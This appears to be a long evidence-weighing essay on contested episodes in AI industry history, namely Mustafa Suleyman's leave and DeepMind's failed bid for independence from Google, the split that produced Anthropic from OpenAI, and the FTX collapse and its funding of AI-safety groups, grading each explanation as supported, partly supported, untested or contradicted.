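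More serious allegations followed in August 2021, two years after the leave began. Tech Brew's *After DeepMind's cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) summarizes an investigation by Insider, which reported years of complaints about bullying and public humiliation. At least two of the incidents reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. Suleyman's apologies cover harsh management in general and do not confirm these incidents or the payments.

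Staff may have had few good ways to complain. A CNBC source said several complaints went to a member of the outside panel DeepMind set up to monitor its health work, an unusual place to report a manager. Matt Whaley, a union official who advised DeepMind employees, told the journalist Parmy Olson that they were unusually afraid of repercussions for speaking to management. DeepMind declined to comment on his remarks. Another member of the health panel, the investor Eileen Burbidge, said she was glad the companies had taken the claims seriously and was still a fan of Suleyman.

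The official explanation for the leave is *partly supported*. Suleyman did take time off, and he may well have been exhausted, but DeepMind left out a reason that was at least as important. The rival explanation, that he lost his job running teams because of complaints about his management, is *supported*. The companies and Suleyman both confirmed its main facts, and the companies themselves linked the complaints to the loss of that job. Nobody has said on the record that the complaints also triggered the leave, though the order of events makes this likely. The claim that the decision was mutual and the theory of a rift with Google are both *untested*.

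The companies called his next job an "individual contributor role", which suggests a demotion, while Tech Brew placed him two steps below Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Both descriptions can be true of a senior executive without a large team. He left Google in January 2022 for the venture capital firm Greylock, as Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* reports.

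### The ethics board promised at the sale

DeepMind's founders had worried about Google's control of their research since before the sale, and they made an ethics board a condition of it. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 feature in the Economist's magazine 1843, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to his unnamed source, the contract gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind might build. If so, Google bought DeepMind while agreeing not to fully control the most valuable product it might create. Neither side has published the contract.

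Google and DeepMind never announced who was on the board, and accounts differ on whether it ever met. *Supremacy* (2024), Olson's book on the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a first meeting in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Google then dropped the idea, partly on the ground that some members had conflicts of interest, since Musk was backing other AI work. But a person close to the discussions told Hugh Langley and Martin Coulter, for their September 2021 Insider investigation of the separation plans, that the board had never met.

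The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because one meeting might not count as a working board. In both, the board oversaw nothing. The promise that Google would set up an effective ethics board is therefore *contradicted* by what happened, although the reason Google gave for stopping is *untested*. Musk did have a conflict of interest once he had co-founded a competitor, but Google could have replaced him and kept the board.

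### The structures DeepMind proposed

With no ethics board in place, the founders tried to change who owned or controlled the laboratory. The attempt went through several forms:

1. In 2015 Google reorganized itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, with several semi-independent businesses beside the search engine. Olson's book reports that DeepMind's founders discussed becoming one of these. Alphabet would still have owned DeepMind, so this would have given them more freedom in daily management but no legal protection.
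2. DeepMind's leaders also put forward a partial spin-out, as Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* In a partial spin-out, the parent company gives up some of its ownership and keeps the rest.
3. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, the leaders told employees that they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", according to Langley and Coulter. No such legal form exists. The name was meant to convey that the technology would affect the whole world.
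4. The later talks were about turning DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee. This British form has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a small sum if the company fails, and many charities use it.

The last proposal was modelled on a nonprofit. According to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), the founders supported it because they believed a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Langley and Coulter describe the terms under discussion. Alphabet would continue funding DeepMind and receive an exclusive licence to its technology, and in return it would accept limits such as a ban on using the technology for weapons or surveillance. A new review board would include outsiders as well as executives from both companies.

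The proposed separation would have taken formal power from Google but left it with much of the practical power. As the only funder and customer, Alphabet could have threatened to cut DeepMind's budget whenever the two disagreed about a use of the technology.

Public filings show that in 2019 DeepMind registered a company called DeepMind Labs Limited and a new holding company with Companies House, the UK's register of companies. The filings do not list a purpose, but people involved in the registrations told Insider that they were preparing for a separation. Suleyman went on leave the same year. Whether losing him weakened DeepMind's position is untested, but the talks continued for more than a year after he had gone, so they cannot have depended on him alone.

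Google called off the talks in late April 2021. Olson first reported this in the Wall Street Journal a month later, again citing unnamed people. Her sources said that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's work, seven years after Google bought the company.

### Why the talks failed

Many outlets covered the end of the talks in May 2021, but most repeated Olson's article, so they add little independent evidence. They differ mainly in the motive they assign to Google.

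Most of them pointed to commercial interest. Fudzilla presumed that Google wanted control of the technology, and noted that Pichai had called AI the key to the company's future. A Verge article, copied in techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, argued that Google was paying for DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its researchers. This is plausible, and it is hard to think of another reason for a company to keep such an expensive laboratory, but it is an inference from Google's situation. No email, board minute or sworn statement from 2021 shows why Google's executives refused, so the explanation is untested.

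Later events make this outcome look more certain than it was. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the combined laboratory now builds Google's most important models. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 19 months after the talks ended. An executive who says today that Google could obviously never have let DeepMind go may be making the same mistake Fischhoff's students made about the Gurkhas.

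DeepMind's dependence on Google is much better documented. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In 2020 DeepMind made its first profit, about £44 million on revenue of £826 million, but the revenue came from other Alphabet companies. It also ran its experiments on Google's computers. The claim that DeepMind could not afford to leave without Google's consent is *supported*. This dependence explains why the founders had to negotiate and why they had no good reply when Google refused. It does not explain why Google refused, because Alphabet was going to pay for DeepMind whether or not it separated.

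The founders' own choices account for the rest. They sold the whole company in 2014, when they needed money and computing power, and relied on a contract for protection. As the sole owner, Google could then refuse any change to DeepMind's structure, and the founders could only persuade it or resign. Hassabis and Legg stayed after the talks collapsed. The ownership records *support* the claim that the sale was an underlying cause of the failure. It is harder to establish why the two stayed. They may have thought they could do more good inside Google, or valued its computers above their independence, or both.

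The main source for Hassabis's side is Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. These conversations are useful for understanding how Hassabis sees his decisions. But he was recalling those decisions years later, while still running the laboratory for Google, and he did not witness what Google's executives said among themselves.

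### What Google did with the control it kept

The limits on weapons and surveillance in DeepMind's proposal have since become a subject of dispute at Google. Google adopted a similar company-wide pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Google removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June, and a group of London staff have begun campaigning for union recognition.

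An independent DeepMind would not necessarily have refused, though on the terms reported in 2021 it could at least have objected that Alphabet was breaching its licence. OpenAI signed a similar deal with the Pentagon even though it has a nonprofit with a public mission. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products. So legal form alone does not predict how a laboratory will respond to a customer this powerful.

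On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. He became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and said he felt AGI was "close at hand", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). He told staff he wanted time "to focus on the big picture". Google did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, now runs it from California and reports to Pichai.

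Rival explanations appeared within a day. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had been handing over his duties for about a year (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, argues that the official story obscures a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan much the same and said the laboratory was losing some of its remaining independence. They also described a difficult year, in which Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates and several well-known researchers left for competitors. Google denies that power is moving to California and says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and freedom over its research.

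These accounts could all be accurate, since Hassabis may have wanted to return to science while Google wanted a manager closer to its headquarters. The official explanation is untested because the sources who support it and most of those who doubt it are anonymous. Google's promise of research autonomy will be easier to check. It resembles the assurances of 2014, though this time nobody has reported a contract backing it.

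## Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Hassabis and Legg stayed at DeepMind after failing to change who controlled it. At OpenAI, researchers with similar worries left and founded a competitor, Anthropic. Their leader was Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, who had joined in 2016 and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT.

OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's exit on 29 December 2020. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with them. Earlier that month, Amodei had told staff that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. The announcement mentioned no disagreement, but Altman added that OpenAI's focus on safety research "has never been stronger", which reads like a reply to criticism.

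The parting was less friendly than it sounded. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), and he described the split in The Atlantic in September 2026. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, and *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), by 量子位, summarize his article in detail in Chinese. By this account, Amodei and six others announced their resignations at an online staff meeting in December 2020. Jack Clark, the head of policy, typed "I love you all" into the chat. OpenAI then cut all seven off from the meeting, closed their email accounts and locked their laptops.

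The seven had been planning in a private chat channel called "BATNA", a business-school acronym for the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Their lawyers settled the terms of what the group called "the divorce". The group could recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, but not for a year after that, and could take some research documents. Each side also promised not to disparage the other in public, so the warm words of December 2020 are weak evidence of why anyone left.

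Nearly a dozen people left OpenAI along with Amodei and his sister Daniela, who was also an executive there, according to Keach Hagey's history of the rift in the Wall Street Journal (March 2026, reprinted by To Vima). Hagey also wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025). Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, left in January 2021 as well, but he set up his own research group, so his exit is not good evidence about the others' motives.

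A long memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI partly supports the official explanation, that the group wanted to do more research and less product work. The memo contrasted "market" companies, which improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. But the official explanation left out three years of quarrels.

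### Disagreement over safety

In July 2023 Amodei said he had quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). In a later interview reported by NDTV, he said OpenAI's leaders had come to accept his argument that bigger models with more data and computing power would keep improving, but he was not convinced by their approach to developing such models responsibly.

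The best evidence that he meant this comes from 2017, when he had no company to promote. That autumn, an adviser Amodei had hired suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the nonprofit could coordinate AI companies and governments. Hagey reports that Brockman saw in this a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments, including those of Russia and China. Five people told Roose about a "Countries Plan" to auction rights to the technology. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually seize AGI anyway, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it.

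In December 2017, Amodei emailed both men and other executives to object that the plan would make an arms race worse and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He also considered quitting. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Even if OpenAI is right about the plan, the email shows what Amodei feared at the time.

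Amodei's habits at work were consistent with this. He wrote early OpenAI memos on computers that were never connected to the internet, to keep hackers out, The Information reports. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of The Information's profile of Amodei, adds that he kept much of his team's code private while OpenAI still encouraged open sharing. Before training on GPT-3 began, his safety team worried that the model might reach AGI, which delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. The team was badly mistaken about GPT-3, but its fear was probably sincere, since it held up OpenAI's largest investment.

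Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, also gives safety a central role. In Hao's account, Anthropic's founders disagreed fundamentally with OpenAI's other executives about how seriously to take the risk that AI could devastate civilization.

Brockman sees a different disagreement of principle, which he traces to a conversation in early 2016 at the San Francisco house that the Amodeis shared with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky ran a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources, and he later married Daniela and joined OpenAI's board. Brockman argued that AI's makers should tell all Americans what was coming. Dario Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to publicize the boldest forecasts, and Amodei would have told the government first. Brockman came to regard this as a core difference between OpenAI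 and Anthropic, but he formed that view knowing about Anthropic, and hindsight may have made the conversation seem more important than it did at the time.

The evidence partly supports the safety explanation. Amodei's concern about safety was real and years old, but he stayed for three years after the 2017 email, so the concern does not explain why he left when he did. His public accounts also leave out other grievances that seem to have mattered about as much.

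### The Microsoft deal and commercial work

Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report from around the time of Anthropic's launch. In it, two people familiar with the split said it "followed differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's 2019 investment. Readers could easily take "followed" to mean "was caused by".

In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left because of the Microsoft deal or because he opposed commercialization. He had helped build and commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the dispute was over how to build and commercialize such models.

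The timing supports Amodei's account that he did not leave over the Microsoft deal. Microsoft invested in July 2019, and Amodei stayed for another 17 months. A few months after the deal, he asked for and received a promotion to vice president. In his farewell memo, he also allowed for a quarter of a company's work to be commercial.

However, Roose reports that Amodei disliked OpenAI's turn towards business, because its founders had promised research free from the need to make a financial return. The terms of the Microsoft deal also caused a serious quarrel. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, commits it to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI, and to help that project instead. Amodei thought this would most likely mean letting the other project acquire OpenAI, so he insisted that Microsoft have no veto over a future acquisition. Altman told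 him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei came to believe that Altman had given way to get the deal done, or had never raised the point, and had then lied about it.

Anyone with the negotiating drafts could easily check what Altman said to Microsoft, but the case against him, as Roose presents it, is Amodei's inference. The explanation that Amodei left because he objected to the deal is therefore *partly supported*. The two men fought over its terms, and the fight damaged their relationship, but there is no good evidence that Amodei would have stayed if OpenAI had found the money elsewhere.

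### Distrust of Altman and Brockman

Amodei's recent explanations are mostly about trust. According to The Decoder, he said in 2025 that he did not leave over technical disagreements. He led the GPT-3 project, but people above him decided on governance, safety research and releases. He saw no point in working for someone "whose motivations are not sincere, who's not an honest person". In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", Business Today (2026) reports.

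By then Amodei was talking about his main competitor, so his interviews alone would be weak evidence. But he had also kept private notes while he was at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz obtained memos by Amodei and, separately, by Sutskever, which they describe as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* quotes a passage saying that Amodei's notes and related documents chart a shift in his thinking. His distrust therefore began before he had a rival company to promote. The notes are still one-sided, because he was recording times he felt Altman had misled him.

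One dispute concerned the private test of GPT-3. Amodei asked for a list of approved customers, and Altman sent him one. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

Hagey describes another incident from early 2018, after Musk had left. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Strictly speaking, Altman could have kept both promises, since having the power to fire a chief executive is not the same as running the company. But Amodei could reasonably feel that Altman had not told him something important.

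In Hagey's history, the worst scene came a few months after Amodei's promotion, when Altman called the siblings into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, so Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him. According to Hao's book, as reported by Fortune (2025), they described his tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

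In long interviews with Farrow and Marantz, Altman attributed criticism of his honesty to having avoided conflict too much, especially early in his career. That would explain why he gave different people incompatible assurances, but not why he would deny something he had said a minute earlier.

Amodei's other reasons for distrusting Brockman included the Countries Plan and a round of layoffs in 2017, when Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list every employee's contributions. Between 10 and 20% of the roughly 60 employees lost their jobs, and Amodei considered the process needlessly cruel.

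The claim that Amodei left because he did not trust the two men is *supported*. He took notes at the time, Hagey interviewed people at both companies, and Amodei's conditions for staying would have reduced both men's power over him. Whether Altman deceived him on each occasion remains *untested*, since the public examples mostly come from Amodei's side.

### The contest over research

The quarrel with Brockman was also about who would control OpenAI's most promising work. After the researcher Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT models, Brockman wanted to join the project. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out of it entirely. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his objections to Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified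 that senior executives were using his preferences in their fight. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. He was angry to discover that Altman and Brockman were going to meet former President Obama without him, and annoyed when Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast, because Amodei had contributed more to it. When Altman told the board about Amodei's promotion in November 2019, he wrote that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed not to denigrate other people's projects.

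The truce did not last. In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucracy to get her way. Altman had seen the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point.

Late that year Altman went to Dario Amodei's house and asked him to stay. There are three accounts of what Amodei wanted in return:

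- In Hagey's account, he insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.
- In Roose's account, he made several demands, including a veto for the safety team over new products. He expected Altman to refuse but hoped to force a compromise.
- Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He said that Altman neither accepted nor refused these conditions.

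All three accounts could describe parts of one negotiation. A person who says he cannot work with a colleague may be asking for the colleague's dismissal, or just for a separate reporting line. Sutskever's account is the only one given under oath, which would normally count in its favour, but he also said that he did not know the conditions precisely. He was not neutral either. OpenAI's 2020 announcement describes him and Amodei as co-leaders in setting its research direction, so putting Amodei in charge of all research would have reduced Sutskever's authority. By 2023 Sutskever also wanted Altman fired, partly because he thought Altman set executives against each other, and his account of Altman leaving two rivals without a clear answer fits that complaint well.

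The explanation that the founders left because of a contest over research is *partly supported*. The contest clearly took place and made it harder for Amodei to stay, but no account shows that he left simply because he lost it. He had won the fight over the language project and received his promotion. The more specific claim that he demanded Brockman's dismissal is *untested*.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to settle the dispute, for example by letting Dario Amodei report to it or by giving a safety team a veto. But in Hagey's account, Altman and Amodei had the decisive conversation at Amodei's home. The board was also awkwardly placed to judge the dispute because one of its members, Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei.

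### Did Amodei want safety or power?

Roose reports that people who work at OpenAI have privately called the Amodeis power-hungry and accused them of making a show of virtue. An interview-based profile in Big Technology reports that some people see Dario Amodei as a safety-minded leader, while others see a "control-oriented 'doomer'".

The two motives are hard to separate. Amodei had good reason to want control over research if he thought that careless leaders might cause a catastrophe, but safety was also a good argument for getting control if that was what he mainly wanted. One former colleague recalled that he would announce that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that "because of safety" became a shortcut to winning any argument. Staff outside the safety team found this infuriating, but a sincere person might well have argued the same way.

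The two motives are easier to tell apart in choices where they would have led Amodei in different directions. His fight over the Microsoft contract is one of the more informative examples. He was defending the charter's promise, which could have forced OpenAI, including his own research division, to stop competing and help a rival. Someone who mostly wanted to run the leading laboratory would have had little reason to defend that promise. In 2019 he also considered moving to DeepMind, where he could hardly have expected to be in charge.

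Amodei's complaints about publicity and the Obama meeting suggest a motive other than safety, unless we assume that he needed a public profile to influence policy, which seems generous. His dispute with Brockman could fit either motive. The Countries Plan gave Amodei a reason to doubt Brockman's judgement about dangerous technology, but Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman was an ordinary workplace problem. The safety veto is also ambiguous, because Amodei's own allies would have held it.

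Amodei's motives would be clearer if Altman had offered him only safeguards or only power, such as a veto for an independent safety committee with no change to Amodei's job, or control of all research with no new safeguards. No published account mentions either offer, so we do not know which he would have taken. Drafts of his terms and his emails with Altman from late 2020 might show what he was willing to give up. Until someone publishes them, the claims that power was his main motive and that he wanted it only for the sake of safety are both untested. Most likely he wanted both power and safety, and found it easy to believe that OpenAI would be safer with him in control.

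Most of this evidence concerns Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's seven founders. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who studied how models improve with size, suggested starting a company with everyone who cared about safety. Daniela Amodei had her own conflict with Brockman. She said in 2022 that the founders "really just wanted the opportunity" to get the group together for a focused research bet on steerable, interpretable and reliable AI. For some of them, loyalty to colleagues may have mattered more than the disputes between executives.

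### What Anthropic's later conduct can show

Critics and admirers both cite Anthropic's record as proof of what its founders wanted. According to Roose, in 2021 Amodei imagined a safety lab of about 50 people and thought building AGI would cost roughly $10 billion. Anthropic now has thousands of employees. 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手* reports that the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion, making each of the seven founders' stakes worth more than $20 billion. Amodei has admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, 2026). The founders may also have sped up the race they worried about. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that without the two companies' rivalry, the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly.

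Anthropic's growth is weak evidence of why its founders left OpenAI, because conduct is evidence of a motive only if that motive made it more likely than the alternatives did. Founders who thought that safety research required the most capable models would have raised billions to build them, and so would founders who wanted to beat Altman. The size of the founders' fortunes is even weaker evidence, because nobody in 2020 could have counted on it.

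The same caution applies to evidence in the founders' favour. Anthropic gave a purpose trust a say in choosing its board, and this year it kept its restrictions on military use and lost Pentagon business as a result. But the company now profits from a reputation for safety, and Hagey reports that its internal brand strategy presents it as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors. Merger talks with OpenAI in November 2023, which might have put Amodei in charge of both companies, failed, but he could have had practical reasons to decline, regardless of what he wanted in 2020.

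Anthropic's earliest choices are more useful evidence, because the founders made them before they had much money or reputation to protect. In 2022 the company finished training a first version of its chatbot, Claude, and held it back for months, saying that it wanted more safety testing and did not want to start a race. OpenAI reached the public first with ChatGPT. The decision to wait was expensive and fits the concerns in Amodei's 2017 email. But it is only modest evidence about why he resigned, because he made it about a year and a half later, when he had different colleagues and no boss to distrust.

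## The collapse of FTX and the AI safety groups it funded

By the end of 2022 Anthropic had raised about $700 million, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He also paid for AI safety research through a charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt nine days after a leak about its finances, and the fund closed.

Bankman-Fried and federal prosecutors gave opposite explanations of the collapse, and a month-long criminal trial tested both. Leaders of effective altruism, the movement he and many of his grantees belonged to, had to explain why they had trusted him. No court has examined their explanations, so the evidence consists of interviews, forum posts, a regulator's inquiry and an unpublished commissioned review.

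### How customers' money reached Alameda

Bankman-Fried started a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and he controlled both. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court's opinion in his criminal case, describes the relationship between the two. By 2022, FTX's customers were trading $10 to $15 billion a day. Alameda was the largest customer and also the main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other customers can find someone to trade with. In return, FTX gave Alameda credit and let it run a negative balance.

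Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges for Alameda into FTX's code. These let Alameda withdraw as much as it liked and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. Some money that customers thought they were sending to FTX went straight into Alameda's bank account.

If a customer deposited $100 and Alameda took it, FTX's books still showed a $100 balance, but only Alameda's promise to repay backed it. Customers could not see this until many of them tried to withdraw their money at once.

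Alameda's assets were mostly cryptocurrency, and prices fell sharply in 2022. Its net asset value (assets minus debts) dropped from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay lenders with FTX customers' money. Other customer money went to investments, political donations and real estate.

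On 2 November 2022 a crypto news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw, and the FTX-linked tokens that Alameda held collapsed in value. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried stepped aside as chief executive. The leak triggered the collapse, but the underlying cause was that FTX had not kept its customers' deposits where it said they were, so it could not pay everyone who wanted to withdraw.

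### The end of the Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in early 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and as much as $1 billion, according to ChainCatcher's *FTX Charity Fund FTX Future Fund team collectively resigns*. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported in March 2023 that the fund had given more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months.

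AI safety received only part of that, since the fund also supported work on pandemics and on building the movement. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later counted $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit.

About $33 million went to organizations connected to Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism and advised the fund without pay. TIME lists $17.9 million for Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $1.2 million for an Oxford research institute. Fortune (2022) noted that Longview's advisers included both MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive.

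Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two colleagues resigned from the FTX Future Fund as FTX collapsed. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, they wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They expected that many grants they had committed to would go unpaid. This official explanation is *supported* because the money had stopped and a jury later found that the business was a fraud.

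Some university researchers never received their grants, while others tried to return theirs before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. US law lets the managers of a bankrupt company recover gifts that it made in the two years before it failed, if it was already insolvent or was trying to cheat its creditors. A supplier who sold the company something at a fair price can usually keep the payment, but a charity's good faith offers little protection because it gave nothing in exchange.

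The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law required. In October 2023 FTX's lawyers asked the bankruptcy court for permission to question the Center for AI Safety about its $6.5 million.

The largest well-documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours and other projects. They paid back $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (Robinson, *EV updates*, 2023). The British charity returned $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. Some of the money came from other donors, who agreed to let their gifts go towards the settlement.

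### Short of cash, or fraudulent?

Bankman-Fried has said since 2022 that FTX was solvent and merely ran short of cash. At his trial in October 2023 he told the jury that he had made mistakes but defrauded nobody. He said the biggest mistake by far was not having a dedicated risk management team at FTX. He said he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion, but believed it could repay because its assets exceeded all its debts by about $10 billion. On that basis he tweeted during the run that FTX and its assets were "fine". He deleted the tweet when the surplus shrank to nearly zero.

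Prosecutors answered with testimony from his closest colleagues:

- Ellison said he told her to send a lender a false balance sheet, so that Alameda would appear to have more assets than it did.
- Wang said he knew at the time that using customers' money was wrong, because they had not agreed to it and Bankman-Fried had publicly promised not to do it.
- Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, said Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to hear that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX. Singh also said Bankman-Fried had him backdate and falsify FTX's revenue figures.
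- Can Sun, FTX's top lawyer, said Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money, and was not at all surprised to hear that the facts did not support any.

Ellison, Wang and Singh had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors, which gave them a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. But some of the evidence did not depend on their cooperation. An Alameda engineer testified about a secretly recorded staff meeting at which Ellison said Bankman-Fried had decided to repay the loans with customers' money. She was still running Alameda at the time and had no deal with prosecutors. The privileges in FTX's code are also hard to explain as a simple failure of risk management.

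In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him in March 2024 to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) puts the theft from customers at $8 billion.

On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had wrongly stopped him from showing that FTX's investments could have repaid everyone in full. Three appeals judges unanimously rejected this argument on 12 June 2026. Judge Parker relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision, which holds that using a material lie to get someone's money is fraud even if the liar doesn't intend the victim to lose money overall. FTX's customers were therefore victims as soon as their money moved to Alameda, even if Bankman-Fried sincerely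 expected to return it.

The same week, the Justice Department's database showed that Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon (Grinstein, *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, 2026; ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). A pardon would free him from punishment but not change the evidence.

The courts never had to decide whether FTX was solvent, because solvency was no defence. Bankman-Fried still maintains that it was, and defines solvency as having more assets than liabilities. The crypto critic Molly White calls this definition his own invention. That seems a little harsh, since US bankruptcy law also compares assets with debts. The bigger problem is how he values the assets. Alameda held a lot of tokens whose price depended on confidence in FTX, so they lost their value just when customers wanted to be paid. He testified that nearly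 $10 billion of surplus disappeared within days.

Bankman-Fried also blames FTX's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. He alleges that the firm contacted prosecutors on 9 November 2022 without telling him, arranged for John Ray to replace him, and then earned hundreds of millions of dollars from the bankruptcy. The appeals court considered only whether the firm had become part of the prosecution, and agreed with Kaplan that it had not. The lawyers may well have profited from the bankruptcy, but FTX had stopped paying withdrawals by 8 November, the day before the alleged call.

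The claim that FTX ran out of cash is *supported* and undisputed. The claim that it was solvent when it failed is *untested*. But "solvent but short of cash" is *contradicted* as an explanation of the collapse, because it leaves out why the cash was missing. The prosecutors' explanation, that Bankman-Fried took customers' money while telling them it was safe, is *supported* by the trial evidence and the verdict.

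### Why creditors repaid in full could still lose

The bankruptcy plan repaid most FTX customers more than 100% of their claims, as Bankman-Fried's supporters can point out. But a bankruptcy court converts every claim into dollars at the price on the day of the filing. Bitcoin's price was then unusually low, at about $16,900, partly because FTX's failure had frightened investors.

Take a customer with exactly one bitcoin on the exchange. The plan paid customers with claims under $50,000 about 119%, and the first payments went out in February 2025, when a bitcoin cost roughly $95,000:

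- Claim: $16,900
- Payment: 1.19 × $16,900 = $20,111
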